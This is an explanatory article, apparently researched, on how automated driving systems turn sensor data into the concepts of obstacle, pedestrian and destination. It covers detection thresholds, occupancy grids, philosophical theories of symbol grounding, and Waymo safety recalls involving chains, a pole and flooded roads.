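# What obstacle, pedestrian and destination must mean for a self-driving car

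## How a self-driving car gets from sensor readings to movement

A self-driving car is a mobile robot that carries people or goods on public roads without a human driver. Engineers call the hardware and software that drive it an automated driving system, or ADS. An ADS must act on at least three concepts that human drivers also use: an obstacle, which the car must not hit; a pedestrian, who is a person on the road; and a destination, where the trip is going. People understand all three before they learn to drive, but an ADS has only the lists of numbers, category names and rules that its developers built or trained into it. Whether the car stops for someone can depend on how closely those numbers and names match what the three words mean in traffic.

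Driverless cars are a commercial service in several countries. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. By its own count, it offered fully autonomous rides in 14 cities in September, and it had added Las Vegas by October. It has about 4,000 cars and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026). In California, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

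The other large operators are harder to compare. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) counts 1,507 Tesla vehicles on Texas's register for driverless operation in mid-November, against Waymo's 1,321, though a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. Tesla says its robotaxis have driven more than 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* points out that the company did not make clear whether that includes miles with a human supervisor. In China, Baidu runs a service called Apollo Go. Its third-quarter results, summarised in 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026), report more than 390 million autonomous kilometres (about 240 million miles) by the end of October and a "footprint" of 30 cities, which could include places such as London, where Apollo Go is still testing.

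None of these services drives everywhere. Each ADS has an operational design domain, meaning the places and conditions in which its developers designed it to drive. The places can be drawn on a map. When Waymo opened rides to the Las Vegas airport in October 2026, its service area there was 24 square miles. Conditions are harder to define because they can change on the same streets. Waymo stopped service in San Antonio for five months after its cars got stuck on flooded roads, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*.

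### From sensor readings to a box with a score

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph inside its operational design domain, and a person is standing at the kerb 30 metres ahead. Perception, the part of the ADS that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, starts with raw measurements. A camera supplies a grid of coloured pixels, in which the person is a small patch. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light takes about 200 nanoseconds to travel 30 metres and back, and the sensor uses that delay to calculate the distance to whatever reflected the pulse. The person appears in lidar data as a scatter of points in three-dimensional space. A radar measures distance in a similar way with radio waves, and it can also use the shift in the echo's frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding.

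Developers combine these sensors because each has weaknesses. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part I* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020) lists lidars that measure distance to within 2 centimetres and reach up to 300 metres, whereas a pair of cameras judging depth by parallax can be off by about a metre at 100 metres. Cameras, however, capture colour and fine texture. The simplest kind of radar cannot detect an object that isn't moving relative to it, but radar that varies its frequency can.

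Researchers use nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, to train and compare driving software. Each recording car carried the full set of sensors: six cameras, five radars and one lidar. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that vehicles, pedestrians and other foreground objects account for less than 7% of the lidar points, with the rest coming from road surface, buildings, trees and so on. The raw data doesn't mark which few points belong to a person.

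A detector, usually a neural network, finds objects in the sensor readings. For a person at the kerb, it outputs a box, which in nuScenes takes seven numbers: three for position, three for width, length and height, and one for the direction the box faces. It also outputs a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1, for example "pedestrian, 0.83". Many detectors produce the box and the category in a single pass, but detection, which establishes that something is there, is a separate task from classification, which assigns it to a category such as vehicle, pedestrian or other. A car can keep clear of something it has only detected, but Camara and colleagues argue that it has to recognise and track a person to predict the person's movement even in the short term.

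The detector, a neural network, learns to do this from labelled examples. Annotators go through recorded drives and draw a box around each object, marking its category. Waymo's Open Dataset has 12.6 million boxes on lidar data, in four classes: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. The nuScenes dataset uses 23 categories. During training, the network receives a recording and outputs its own boxes and scores. A formula called a loss function measures how far these are from the annotators' boxes, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the network produces good boxes for scenes that no one has labelled.

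The network therefore learns to reproduce the annotators' decisions, including their conventions. In nuScenes, for example, Fong and colleagues discarded any box that contained no lidar or radar points, because the object was probably hidden or far away. This is a sensible way to keep a dataset clean, but it means that someone who has just walked behind a parked van can be missing from the labels. A human driver who saw the person walk there would slow down, because the person is still there.

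### What a confidence threshold does

A detector proposes many boxes with low scores, most of them useless, so developers set a confidence threshold and discard every box that scores below it. Ordinary training does not guarantee that eight in ten boxes with a score of 0.8 are right, although people often read the score as a probability.

Choosing the threshold means trading missed pedestrians against false alarms. In an invented example, 20 people are on a street. With the threshold at 0.7, the detector reports 16 pedestrians, of which 15 are real and one is a shadow or a signpost. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 15 out of 16, or about 94%. With the threshold lowered to 0.3, the detector reports 27 pedestrians, of which 19 are real. It now misses one person instead of five,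 but raises eight false alarms instead of one. Recall rises to 95% and precision falls to about 70%.

A car should not accept unlimited false alarms to avoid missing a person, because a car that brakes hard for shadows risks being hit from behind. False alarms add up quickly because the detector runs many times a second. At ten frames a second, one false alarm in every 10,000 frames comes to about one every 17 minutes. Moving the detection threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, developers need a better detector, another sensor or more observation time.

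A strict threshold also discards doubtful detections. If the threshold is 0.5 and the person at the kerb gets 0.45, later steps in the software will have no record of them. Camara and colleagues favour passing the probabilities to those later steps, so that a doubtful detection leads to a doubtful prediction and perhaps a slightly lower speed. In 2020 they still found only limited links between low-level detection and higher-level models of behaviour.

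### From a box to the brakes

A box from a single frame cannot show whether the person is standing still or walking. Tracking estimates this by linking detections of the same object over time. A typical tracker predicts where each known object will be in the next frame, looks for a new box near that spot, and uses it to correct the object's estimated position and speed. The car now represents the person as a track, which contains an identifier, a position, a velocity, a size, a category and some measure of uncertainty. Tracking also helps reduce false alarms, since a shadow that produces a box in one frame seldom does so in the next three. However, waiting for confirmation takes time. At ten frames a second, the third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car moving at 30 mph covers 2.7 metres in that time.

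In the nuScenes dataset, each labelled object keeps one category for its whole track because annotators checked that it did. No annotator checks the categories in a live system, and the category it assigns to an object can change from one frame to the next.

Prediction estimates where each tracked object will go. It usually outputs a small set of possible paths, each a list of future positions with a probability, for example 0.9 that a person stays on the kerb and 0.1 that they step off. Developers train prediction models on recorded movement as well. Waymo's motion dataset holds 103,354 clips of 20 seconds each, which the company picked for interesting interactions such as merges and unprotected turns. The labelled boxes around objects in these clips come from a model that Waymo had trained on the hand-labelled data, so a "pedestrian" in this dataset is something that model classified as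 one.

The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, compares candidate manoeuvres. The person can enter this comparison as a constraint, such as a minimum clearance that rules out any path passing too close. They can also enter as a cost. In a much simplified form, the planner picks the manoeuvre with the lowest value of

J = w₁ · (seconds of delay) + w₂ · (probability of collision)

where w₁ and w₂ are weights set by the developers. Suppose that holding speed costs no time and carries a 0.1 probability of collision, while slowing down costs two seconds and cuts the probability to 0.01. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1,000, holding speed scores 100 and slowing down scores 12, so the car slows. With w₂ = 10, the scores are 1 and 2.1, and the car carries on. Detection, tracking and prediction are identical in the two cases. The weight may also depend on the category, with a higher value for a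 pedestrian than for a traffic cone, and then a mistake in classification becomes a mistake in how much room the car leaves.

If the person does step into the road, the controller turns the planner's decision into brake pressure, and the rest is physics. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 13.4 metres per second (30 mph), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels 6.7 metres before it begins to slow and another 12.8 metres before it stops, about 19.5 metres in all. Our pedestrian is 30 metres away, which leaves room. Working backwards, the car can afford a total delay of just under 1.3 seconds, and sensing, detection,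 tracking, prediction, planning and the brakes' own response all have to fit into it. A detector that needs an extra second to settle on "pedestrian" uses up most of that allowance.

### Where the three concepts enter

The system first represents an obstacle at detection, either as a box or as occupied space, which it treats as filled whether or not it has a category for what fills it. The concept of a pedestrian comes in at classification, and later affects which paths the prediction software considers and how much margin the planner keeps.

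The car gets its destination from an address the rider enters, not from its sensors. Routing software searches a stored map for a sequence of lanes that leads there. The planner then favours progress along that route and penalises delay. The nuScenes maps record the centreline of each lane and which lanes connect, and Waymo's research maps include crosswalks, stop signs and driveway entrances. Hubbard notes that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California, and on those trips the company chooses the destination.

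Developers build these systems in two main ways. In a modular chain, separate components carry out the steps above and pass boxes, tracks and predicted paths to one another. In an end-to-end driving model, one neural network turns sensor input into a driving path, and it need not contain an explicit box or category for the person. Many systems mix the two. The modular design makes failures easier to trace, because engineers can read the log and find the step at which the system lost or misclassified the person at the kerb.

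## What it takes for a machine's label to mean something

Suppose two programs receive the same 1,000 photographs of people on streets, and both output "pedestrian" for every one. The first program captions photographs for an archive, so it only has to produce the label. The second runs in a car, where the software should also predict that the person will move, perhaps into the road, and the car should leave more room than it would for a post. The programs' identical scores don't show whether the second program's label has these effects, because a car could label every pedestrian correctly and still treat each one as a post.

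Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists have proposed several accounts of what connects a symbol to the thing it stands for. Four are useful here because each would require something different of a car. None of the four is about self-driving cars, so applying them to driving takes some extrapolation.

### Connecting a word to the senses

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how the symbols in a computer could have meaning for the computer itself, and not only for the people who read its output. He compares the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more symbols. Driving software could have the same problem. A programmer might write that pedestrians have priority at crosswalks, that crosswalks are places where pedestrians cross, and a thousand more such rules, and the program could still be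 unable to pick out a pedestrian on a street.

Harnad's proposed solution builds symbols up from the senses in stages. The system starts with copies of its sensor input, which let it judge how alike two inputs are. It then reduces these copies to the features that reliably separate members of a category from things it could confuse them with. It attaches a name, such as "horse", to those features. Finally, it combines names into descriptions. Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes, but has never seen a zebra, can identify one from the description "horse with stripes".

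Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the features of a category from examples, and a pedestrian detector does roughly that. Its label "pedestrian" is therefore linked to the world in a way that a dictionary entry is not. But Harnad calls category names on their own "an inert taxonomy", because the system cannot yet combine them into statements about the world. On his account, a car would also need to combine labels, much as his example defines a zebra as a horse with stripes. A crossing guard is a pedestrian who is holding a stop sign and directing traffic. A detector may output one box for the person and another for the sign, and unless some later component relates the two, the car will represent the guard only as a pedestrian near a sign.

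### Keeping the word on the same person

Harnad's account explains how a word attaches to a kind of thing, but a car must also link words to individual objects. Roboticists call this problem anchoring. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, define it as creating and maintaining the link between a symbol and the sensor data that come from the same physical object. They divide anchoring into finding the object, tracking it, and reacquiring it after losing it. One of their two test systems was an unmanned aircraft that monitored road traffic.

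The difficult part for a car is reacquiring an object it has lost sight of. Suppose a person walks behind a parked van at 1.4 metres per second and stays hidden for two seconds. At ten frames a second, the car gets no reading of the person for 20 frames, while they walk 2.8 metres. If the software has deleted the track by the time they reappear, it treats them as a new object with no history and needs several more frames to work out that they are walking towards the road. Anchoring requires the car to keep a symbol for the person while its sensors can't detect them, and to keep the same symbol when it changes the person's category. If the software labels a person "vehicle", then switches to "other" and discards the past positions, the car loses the same information even though the person is in full view, as happened before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

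Sensor data rarely match a description exactly. Andersson, Coradeschi and Saffiotti (1999) used fuzzy sets, in which an object can fit a description to some degree, to connect symbols to the cars that an unmanned helicopter's vision system detected. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2001), in *Perceptual Anchoring of Symbols for Action*, extended the approach to plans, including plans that refer to any object of a certain kind. A self-driving car must distinguish these references from references to a particular object. "Stop if there is a pedestrian on the crosswalk" applies to anyone who fits, but "Wait until the pedestrian in front has cleared the lane" is about one person, whom the car must not confuse with someone else who has just reached the far kerb.

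Any robot with a symbolic planner has to solve this problem. Saffiotti (2004), in *Perceptual Anchoring*, observed that developers typically solved it separately for each system and left the solution "hidden in the code". That makes it harder for an outsider to check how long a car keeps a record of someone it can no longer see. Good anchoring also does not ensure that the category is correct. For example, a car could track a person perfectly for a minute under the label "signpost".

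### What a thing offers, whatever its name

The psychologist James Gibson thought that names mattered little. In his 1979 chapter *The Theory of Affordances*, he argues that animals perceive what their surroundings offer them, for good or ill. He called these offerings affordances. They depend on the actor's body, so a surface at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but not to a small child. By the same reasoning, a 1.5-metre gap between two parked vans affords passage to a cyclist but a collision to a car.

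Perceiving an affordance does not require classification. The same stone can serve as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and a person can use it in all these ways without settling what to call it. Gibson describes walking as steering into openings and away from surfaces that could cause injury, and he points out that an approaching surface gives a simple visual warning, because its image expands faster and faster. A little geometry shows how much a car could get from this. An object of width W at distance Z takes up an angle of roughly θ = W/Z in the camera's view. If the car closes on it at a steady speed v, the angle grows at a rate of W·v/Z². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

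θ ÷ (rate of growth of θ) = Z/v

which is the time left before the collision. The width has cancelled out. For something 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 mph), the answer is about 2.2 seconds, whether it is a person, a post or something the detector has no word for.

Gibson also gives an example of how this can fail. Someone may mistake a closed glass door for an open doorway and walk into it, because the clean glass supplies too little visual information about the coming collision. A car would make the same mistake with anything its sensors do not register. Harnad objects more generally that Gibson underestimated how much processing it takes to find affordances in raw sensory input. A car's perception software mostly does this processing.

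People also complicate the idea that a car could manage without categories. Gibson wrote that another person is an object, but "not merely an object", because people start their own movements and respond to what others do. A post affords the same things whether or not the car slows down, but a pedestrian who sees the car slowing may start to cross and block its path. A car that drove by affordances alone would still have to distinguish things that respond to it from things that don't, which is already a large part of the difference between a pedestrian and a post.

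### How a label can be wrong

If "pedestrian" in a detector meant whatever causes the detector to output it, the detector could never be wrong. *Covariance II*, a discussion of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, describes two problems with this definition. Some cats fail to cause the symbol "cat", and some things that are not cats do cause it. Fodor calls the second the disjunction problem. If a life-size advertisement showing a person set off the detector, the symbol would mean "pedestrian or advertisement showing one", and the output would count as correct. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that Harnad's link to the senses does not solve the grounding problem either.

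The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske hold that meaning requires a purpose as well as a causal link. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, defines a thing's function, roughly, as what its predecessors did that explains why things of that type still exist. A state misrepresents when it fails to do what its type is there to do. It can fail often and still have that function. The eyeblink reflex, for example, goes off unnecessarily many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. On this view, when an advertisement triggers the label "pedestrian", the label is a false alarm because developers keep the detector in order to find people.

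Millikan also argues that simple signals can describe and direct at once. A hen's food call both indicates that there is food and brings the chicks to it. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and the monkeys that hear them run into trees, look up or look down. In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau argues that these responses determine what the calls represent. On his account, each call is true in the circumstances where the response would help the monkeys survive. In a car, the prediction software and the planner respond to the label. If they handle "pedestrian" exactly as they handle "post", on this account the label means only something like "thing to steer around".

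Dretske's version gives a larger role to learning. As his critic Stich summarises it, an internal state comes to cause a movement because it indicates some condition, and indicating that condition then becomes its function. Stich points out that such a theory has to give a plausible account of misrepresentation. A trained detector shows why this is hard. The developers wanted the network to find people, but they trained it to match annotators' boxes, which can leave out someone hidden behind a van. A detector that outputs nothing for that person matches the annotations but misses someone the developers wanted it to find. Engineers call the difference between a system's intended and specified behaviour the semantic gap. The functional account doesn't close this gap, but it makes clear that someone has to choose a standard before anyone can count the detector's errors.

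Some errors occur because the list of categories is incomplete. *More about Error* calls an error "forced" when a system has to apply one of its representations and none of them fits. For example, people who have never heard of voles may have no better option than to call one a mouse. Similarly, a detector trained only on Waymo's Open Dataset, whose four classes include no animals, has no correct label for a loose horse. More photographs of pedestrians would not help, but developers could add a category or make the car avoid occupied space even when it has no label for what is there.

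### Whether the car has to understand

The philosopher John Searle would say that none of these additions gives a car understanding. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. By following the rules, he produces answers that Chinese speakers cannot tell from their own, but he understands no Chinese. He concludes that handling symbols according to rules is not enough for understanding, and that a computer running a program does nothing more.

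One common reply was to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, much like a self-driving car. Searle answered that this would only bring more symbols into the room. He could follow every instruction without knowing that some of the symbols came from a camera or that some of his answers moved the robot's legs. According to *Robot Intentionality III*, course notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, Dretske accepted that symbol handling alone is not enough and asked what else a machine would need.

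An engineer could accept all of Searle's argument and still build self-driving cars, because a car that always stops for pedestrians keeps them safe even if it understands nothing. Such a car is safer than a driver who understands what a pedestrian is but is looking at a phone. Harnad similarly conceded that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, and that if ungrounded symbols produce all the performance people want from a machine, there is no reason to demand more. But he expected grounding to improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

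This reply is right about understanding, but it assumes that people can find out what the car will do, and testing only shows what it has done. If a detector misses a proportion p of pedestrians, the chance that it misses none of n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.3% and n at 1,000, that chance is about 5%, so labelling all 1,000 photographs correctly is good evidence that the miss rate is below 0.3%. But the calculation only covers people who appear in the same mix of situations as those in the photographs. If everyone in them is standing or walking, a network that responds to people and a network that responds to upright shapes on two legs would both score 1,000 out of 1,000, but only the first would detect someone who had fallen over in the road.

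Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Dretske's Compass* gives a simpler example of two descriptions that happen to coincide. A compass points to magnetic north, which is also where polar bears live, but it won't help anyone find the polar bears in a zoo. Harnad describes programs that answered questions about a scene sensibly until an unexpected case revealed missing information, for example that a telephone stays where it is when someone hangs up and leaves the room. Those programs were hand-written, and he hoped that learning would help, but he described learned features as provisional because they separate a category only from the alternatives the network has processed so far.

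A car that behaves correctly in tested cases may still behave wrongly in new ones. Wider testing helps predict how it will behave, as does evidence about what triggers the label and how the rest of the software uses it. Neither requires deciding whether a car can understand.

### Four questions to ask about a label

The four accounts suggest the following questions about any label in a driving system:

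1. Does it apply to the right things, including unusual examples?
2. Does it stay with the same thing over time, including while that thing is out of sight?
3. Does it support the right expectations about what the thing will do?
4. Does it lead the car to the right action?

These questions are a working test drawn from the sources above, not an established standard in philosophy or engineering. The question about the right things comes mainly from Harnad's work, and the one about time mainly from work on anchoring. The question about expectations draws on Gibson's point that people respond to what others do, and the one about action draws on both Gibson and Millikan.

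A label can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a car detects a child at the kerb, labels the child "pedestrian" and keeps tracking the same child after a van passes between them. Its detection score would be perfect even if prediction or planning then failed. If the prediction software models every pedestrian as walking at a steady adult pace, it will not predict that the child will run after a ball. If it does predict the run but the planner gives too little weight to a collision, the car will not slow down.

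## Obstacle: what the car must not drive into

A car can steer around something its software can't classify, but the software still needs a rule for what to steer around. Developers could define an obstacle as any occupied space, whether or not the system has a category for what fills it; as anything on a list of known categories, such as vehicle, cyclist or traffic cone; or as anything whose contact with the car would cause harm. All three definitions include a parked lorry, but they give different results for many other things on roads.

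| On the road ahead | Is the space occupied? | Is it on the list? | Would contact cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | Yes | Perhaps, as debris | Hardly ever |
| Cardboard box | Yes | Perhaps, as debris | Depends on what is inside |
| Steam | A lidar may register it as filled | Seldom | No, but it can hide something that would |
| Hanging chain | Yes, along a very thin line | Seldom | Yes |
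| Downed power line | Yes, but barely above the road surface | Seldom | Yes, possibly without touching the wire |
| Flooded road | Can look like flat road | Seldom | Depends on depth and current |
| Open manhole | No | Seldom | Yes |

Defining an obstacle as occupied space works well for large solid objects, such as a fallen wardrobe. But a car that relied on this definition alone would brake for a drifting bag, and perhaps for steam, whose droplets reflect laser light. It would also drive into an open manhole, because the hole is empty space.

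A list solves the problem of steam by leaving it out, but it also leaves out anything else nobody thought to add. Developers can include a catch-all category such as debris, but annotators then have to decide what belongs in it. The annotation instructions for the nuScenes dataset reserve "debris" for objects too large to drive over safely, such as a tree branch or a full rubbish bag. Each debris label therefore already depends on an annotator's judgement of harm, made from a recording.

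Defining an obstacle by the harm of hitting it comes closest to what drivers mean, but a car's sensors can't measure much of what that harm depends on. An empty box and a box holding a car battery look the same to a camera. A fallen power line can electrify the ground around it if it is live, so utilities tell people to stay about 10 metres away, but a live line looks the same as a dead one. The US National Weather Service warns that a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars, but a camera shows only the water's surface. A car with a precise elevation map could calculate the depth by subtracting the road's stored height from the water's height, but only if its lidar got a usable reflection from the water.

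### How an occupancy grid works

Engineers often apply the occupied-space definition with an occupancy grid, which Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes developed in the 1980s for robots with sonar. The software divides the ground around the car into square cells, perhaps 20 centimetres wide, and stores the probability that something fills each one. A cell usually starts at 0.5 because the software has no information about it yet.

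Each lidar pulse then provides evidence about the cells along its path. The cells it crossed before bouncing back are probably empty, and the cell it bounced back from is probably filled. It gives no information about the cells behind that one, so their values stay the same.

To combine many readings, the software converts each probability p into log-odds:

l = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. Higher probabilities have positive log-odds and lower ones have negative log-odds. The advantage of this form is that the software can update a cell by simple addition:

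new l = old l + ln(r / (1 − r)) − l₀

Here r is the probability the new reading would imply on its own, and l₀ is the log-odds of the cell's starting value, so l₀ is 0 if the cell started at 0.5.

Suppose a single reflection implies a probability of 0.7 that the cell is filled. Each reflection then adds ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.847, to the cell's log-odds, for a total of 2.54 after three. Converted back with p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˡ), the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.70, then 0.84, then about 0.93. If the planner treats every cell above 0.6 as filled, a single reflection is enough to keep the car out of the cell, and the next two make it harder for one contrary reading to let the car back in.

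The addition is valid only if the readings are independent, apart from depending on what is in the cell. Three reflections from the same puff of steam within a fifth of a second are hardly more informative than one, but they still raise the cell's probability to 0.93. Old evidence can also delay the grid's response. If 100 pulses have crossed an empty cell and someone then steps into it, it takes 100 reflections to bring the probability back to 0.5. Developers therefore limit how far the log-odds can go. With a floor at a probability of 0.07, three reflections bring the cell back to 0.5.

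The same arithmetic can erase a real object, such as a hanging chain. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so many can pass above and below a chain one centimetre thick. Suppose that, over four scans, one pulse hits the chain and three pass through the same cell. If each pass implies a probability of 0.3, it subtracts 0.847 from the cell's log-odds. The total is −1.69, which is a probability of about 0.16, so the planner would treat the cell as empty.

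The grid can't represent a manhole as an obstacle, so a car needs a separate check that there is ground to drive on. This check is difficult at a distance. If the lidar is mounted 2 metres above the road, a pulse that enters a 60-centimetre manhole 20 metres ahead drops only 6 centimetres before it hits the far wall, so the reflection looks almost like ordinary road. At 5 metres the drop is 24 centimetres, which is easier to detect, but a car travelling at 30 mph needs almost 20 metres to stop.

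### What learned occupancy adds

A flat grid doesn't record height, so a bridge overhead can look the same in it as a barrier at windscreen level. An occupancy network is a neural network that avoids this problem by predicting which parts of a three-dimensional space are filled. Tesla described one publicly in 2022, and many research groups have built others. The network typically takes images from several cameras, extracts visual features and places them in a block of space around the car. For each small cube in that block, it outputs the probability that the cube is filled. Many versions also output a category for the contents, or an estimate of how they are moving.

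Developers usually make the training labels by combining lidar scans from several moments of a drive, so that surfaces hidden in one scan appear in another. The network can therefore learn to fill in what its sensors don't currently detect, such as the far side of a parked van. An ordinary occupancy grid only accumulates readings, so it can't use the typical shape of a van to infer the hidden side. The network can also work from cameras alone.

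A network learns these expectations from training data, so it has some of the weakness of a category list. It may do worse on a shape that was rare in its training recordings, even though it doesn't have to name the shape. The grid, in contrast, applies the same arithmetic to every reflection, whatever caused it.

Resolution is another limit. A space 80 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6.4 metres high contains 640,000 40-centimetre cubes. A one-centimetre chain passing straight across one of these cubes fills about 0.05% of it. Halving the cubes' width would increase their number to more than 5 million, but the chain would still fill only about 0.2% of each cube it crossed.

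### Testing a detector on things it has no name for

An ordinary detection test can't show how well a system handles unknown objects, because annotators have labelled only the categories on the list. Researchers can instead remove a category, such as all animals, from the training data and test whether the detector still registers that something is there when it sees an animal. They can also collect unusual scenes. The public test set Fishyscapes includes street photographs with objects digitally pasted in, while another, SegmentMeIfYouCan, uses real photographs of things such as animals on roads.

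In these tests the software scores each pixel by how poorly it fits the known categories. One simple method gives a high score wherever the network assigns low confidence to every category. Testers often set the score threshold low enough to catch 95% of the pixels that belong to unknown objects, then measure what share of the other pixels the software flags by mistake.

A good result on this measure can still be useless to a planner. Suppose an unknown object covers 2,000 pixels of a 2-million-pixel image. If the software catches 95% of the object's pixels and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 1,900 pixels correctly and nearly 20,000 incorrectly, so about nine in ten flagged pixels are false alarms. Averaging over pixels also favours large objects. If ten objects cover the 2,000 pixels and one of them covers 1,910, software that finds only that one catches more than 95% of the pixels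 but misses the nine small objects. Some tests therefore count whole objects as well.

These test sets also measure whether a detector finds unusual things, whether or not they are dangerous. A sofa and a layer of fallen blossom are both unusual on a road, but only the sofa is dangerous. A detector that flags both would score well, but the planner would still have to decide which to brake for.

### Why the car cannot brake for everything

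Braking for everything would be safe only on an empty road. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph brakes at 7 metres per second squared for a harmless plastic bag, and a human driver is following one second (13.4 metres) behind. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, they hit the stopped car at about 22 mph.

Braking more gently is much less risky. If the front car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the same driver behind it loses only about 3 metres of the gap before matching its speed. Slowing down also gives the car time to collect more evidence, since a bag may shift in the wind or a vehicle ahead may drive over the object without trouble. But at that braking rate the car needs about 45 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes start to work. Gentle braking is therefore an option only if the detector registers the object early, when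 the object covers few pixels and the detector's score is least reliable.

Developers can also make the car wait for confirmation before it brakes hard, as Uber did before the fatal crash in Tempe, but the wait leaves less time to stop for a real hazard.

A stopped car can delay other traffic, including ambulances, even if nobody runs into it. During heavy rain on November 18, 2026, one Waymo vehicle blocked traffic at a flooded San Francisco intersection and another sat disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo paused its service again before the next storms and said it was helping keep routes clear for emergency crews, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

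### A chain and a pole

Safety recalls show how these choices have worked out in service. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must describe the defect in a report to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a self-driving car, the repair is often a software update. The reports are short, but many contain enough detail to judge whether the car failed to detect something or detected it and misjudged it.

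In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because the vehicles could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the agency had opened an investigation a year earlier and cited seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo later told the agency about nine more, the last in December 2024. No one was hurt. Waymo had finished installing the new software on all the cars by December 26, 2024, more than four months before it filed the recall, and said the update made such collisions much less likely.

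In its filing, Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barrier, without specifying which. The cars may have missed the chains, as in the grid example above, or detected them but judged them harmless. Better sensing would help only in the first case.

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be present for such a crash: the pole was within the boundaries of the road, with no hard edge on the map between it and the driving surface; the perception software gave it a low "damage score"; it was in the car's intended path; and nothing else near it was something the car would have avoided.

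The car had detected this pole but misjudged it. Waymo did not define the damage score in the filing, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do, which would make it a working version of the harm definition. Such a score lets a car drive through a plastic bag, but an error in the score can also let it hit something dangerous that it has correctly detected. Waymo changed the software in all 672 affected vehicles and added hard edges to the map near poles. The map can now help the car avoid a pole even if the score is wrong again, but not a box that fell off a lorry ten minutes ago.

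### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). This was another case in which the car detected the hazard but misjudged it. Slowing down for a doubtful object makes sense if the car uses the extra time to find out more and stops if the doubt remains.

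Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when flood risk was high. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not require the car to judge water better.

The remedy depended on knowing about the flood in advance. In Atlanta later that May, the streets flooded before the National Weather Service sent a flash flood advisory. In *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), a passenger told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that her car entered a flooded road at normal speed. It later got stuck under a bridge in the lane with the deeper water, while other cars got through in the lane to its left. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather alert would predict.

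Her account suggests that the car either failed to detect the water or judged it shallow, and Waymo has not published data that would show which. Waymo said a different Atlanta car had "encountered a flooded road and stopped", as quoted in Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads*. Engadget reported that a Waymo vehicle had driven through a heavily flooded street before getting stuck for about an hour.

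By September Waymo had resumed rides in San Antonio with software that it said was better at detecting floodwater, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Two months later, its cars blocked streets in San Francisco. They may have stopped because they now detected the water, or the water may have disabled them. Reports of stalled cars fit either explanation. The software must keep a car out of water that could sweep it away, without stopping so readily that the car blocks the street. Waymo avoided both problems in the next storms by pausing service before they arrived.

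### Barriers with room to drive through

Some barriers work because drivers know what they mean. A row of traffic cones closes a lane even though a car could fit between the cones. A car that avoided only occupied space could drive through a gap without touching anything, then hit a road worker further along.

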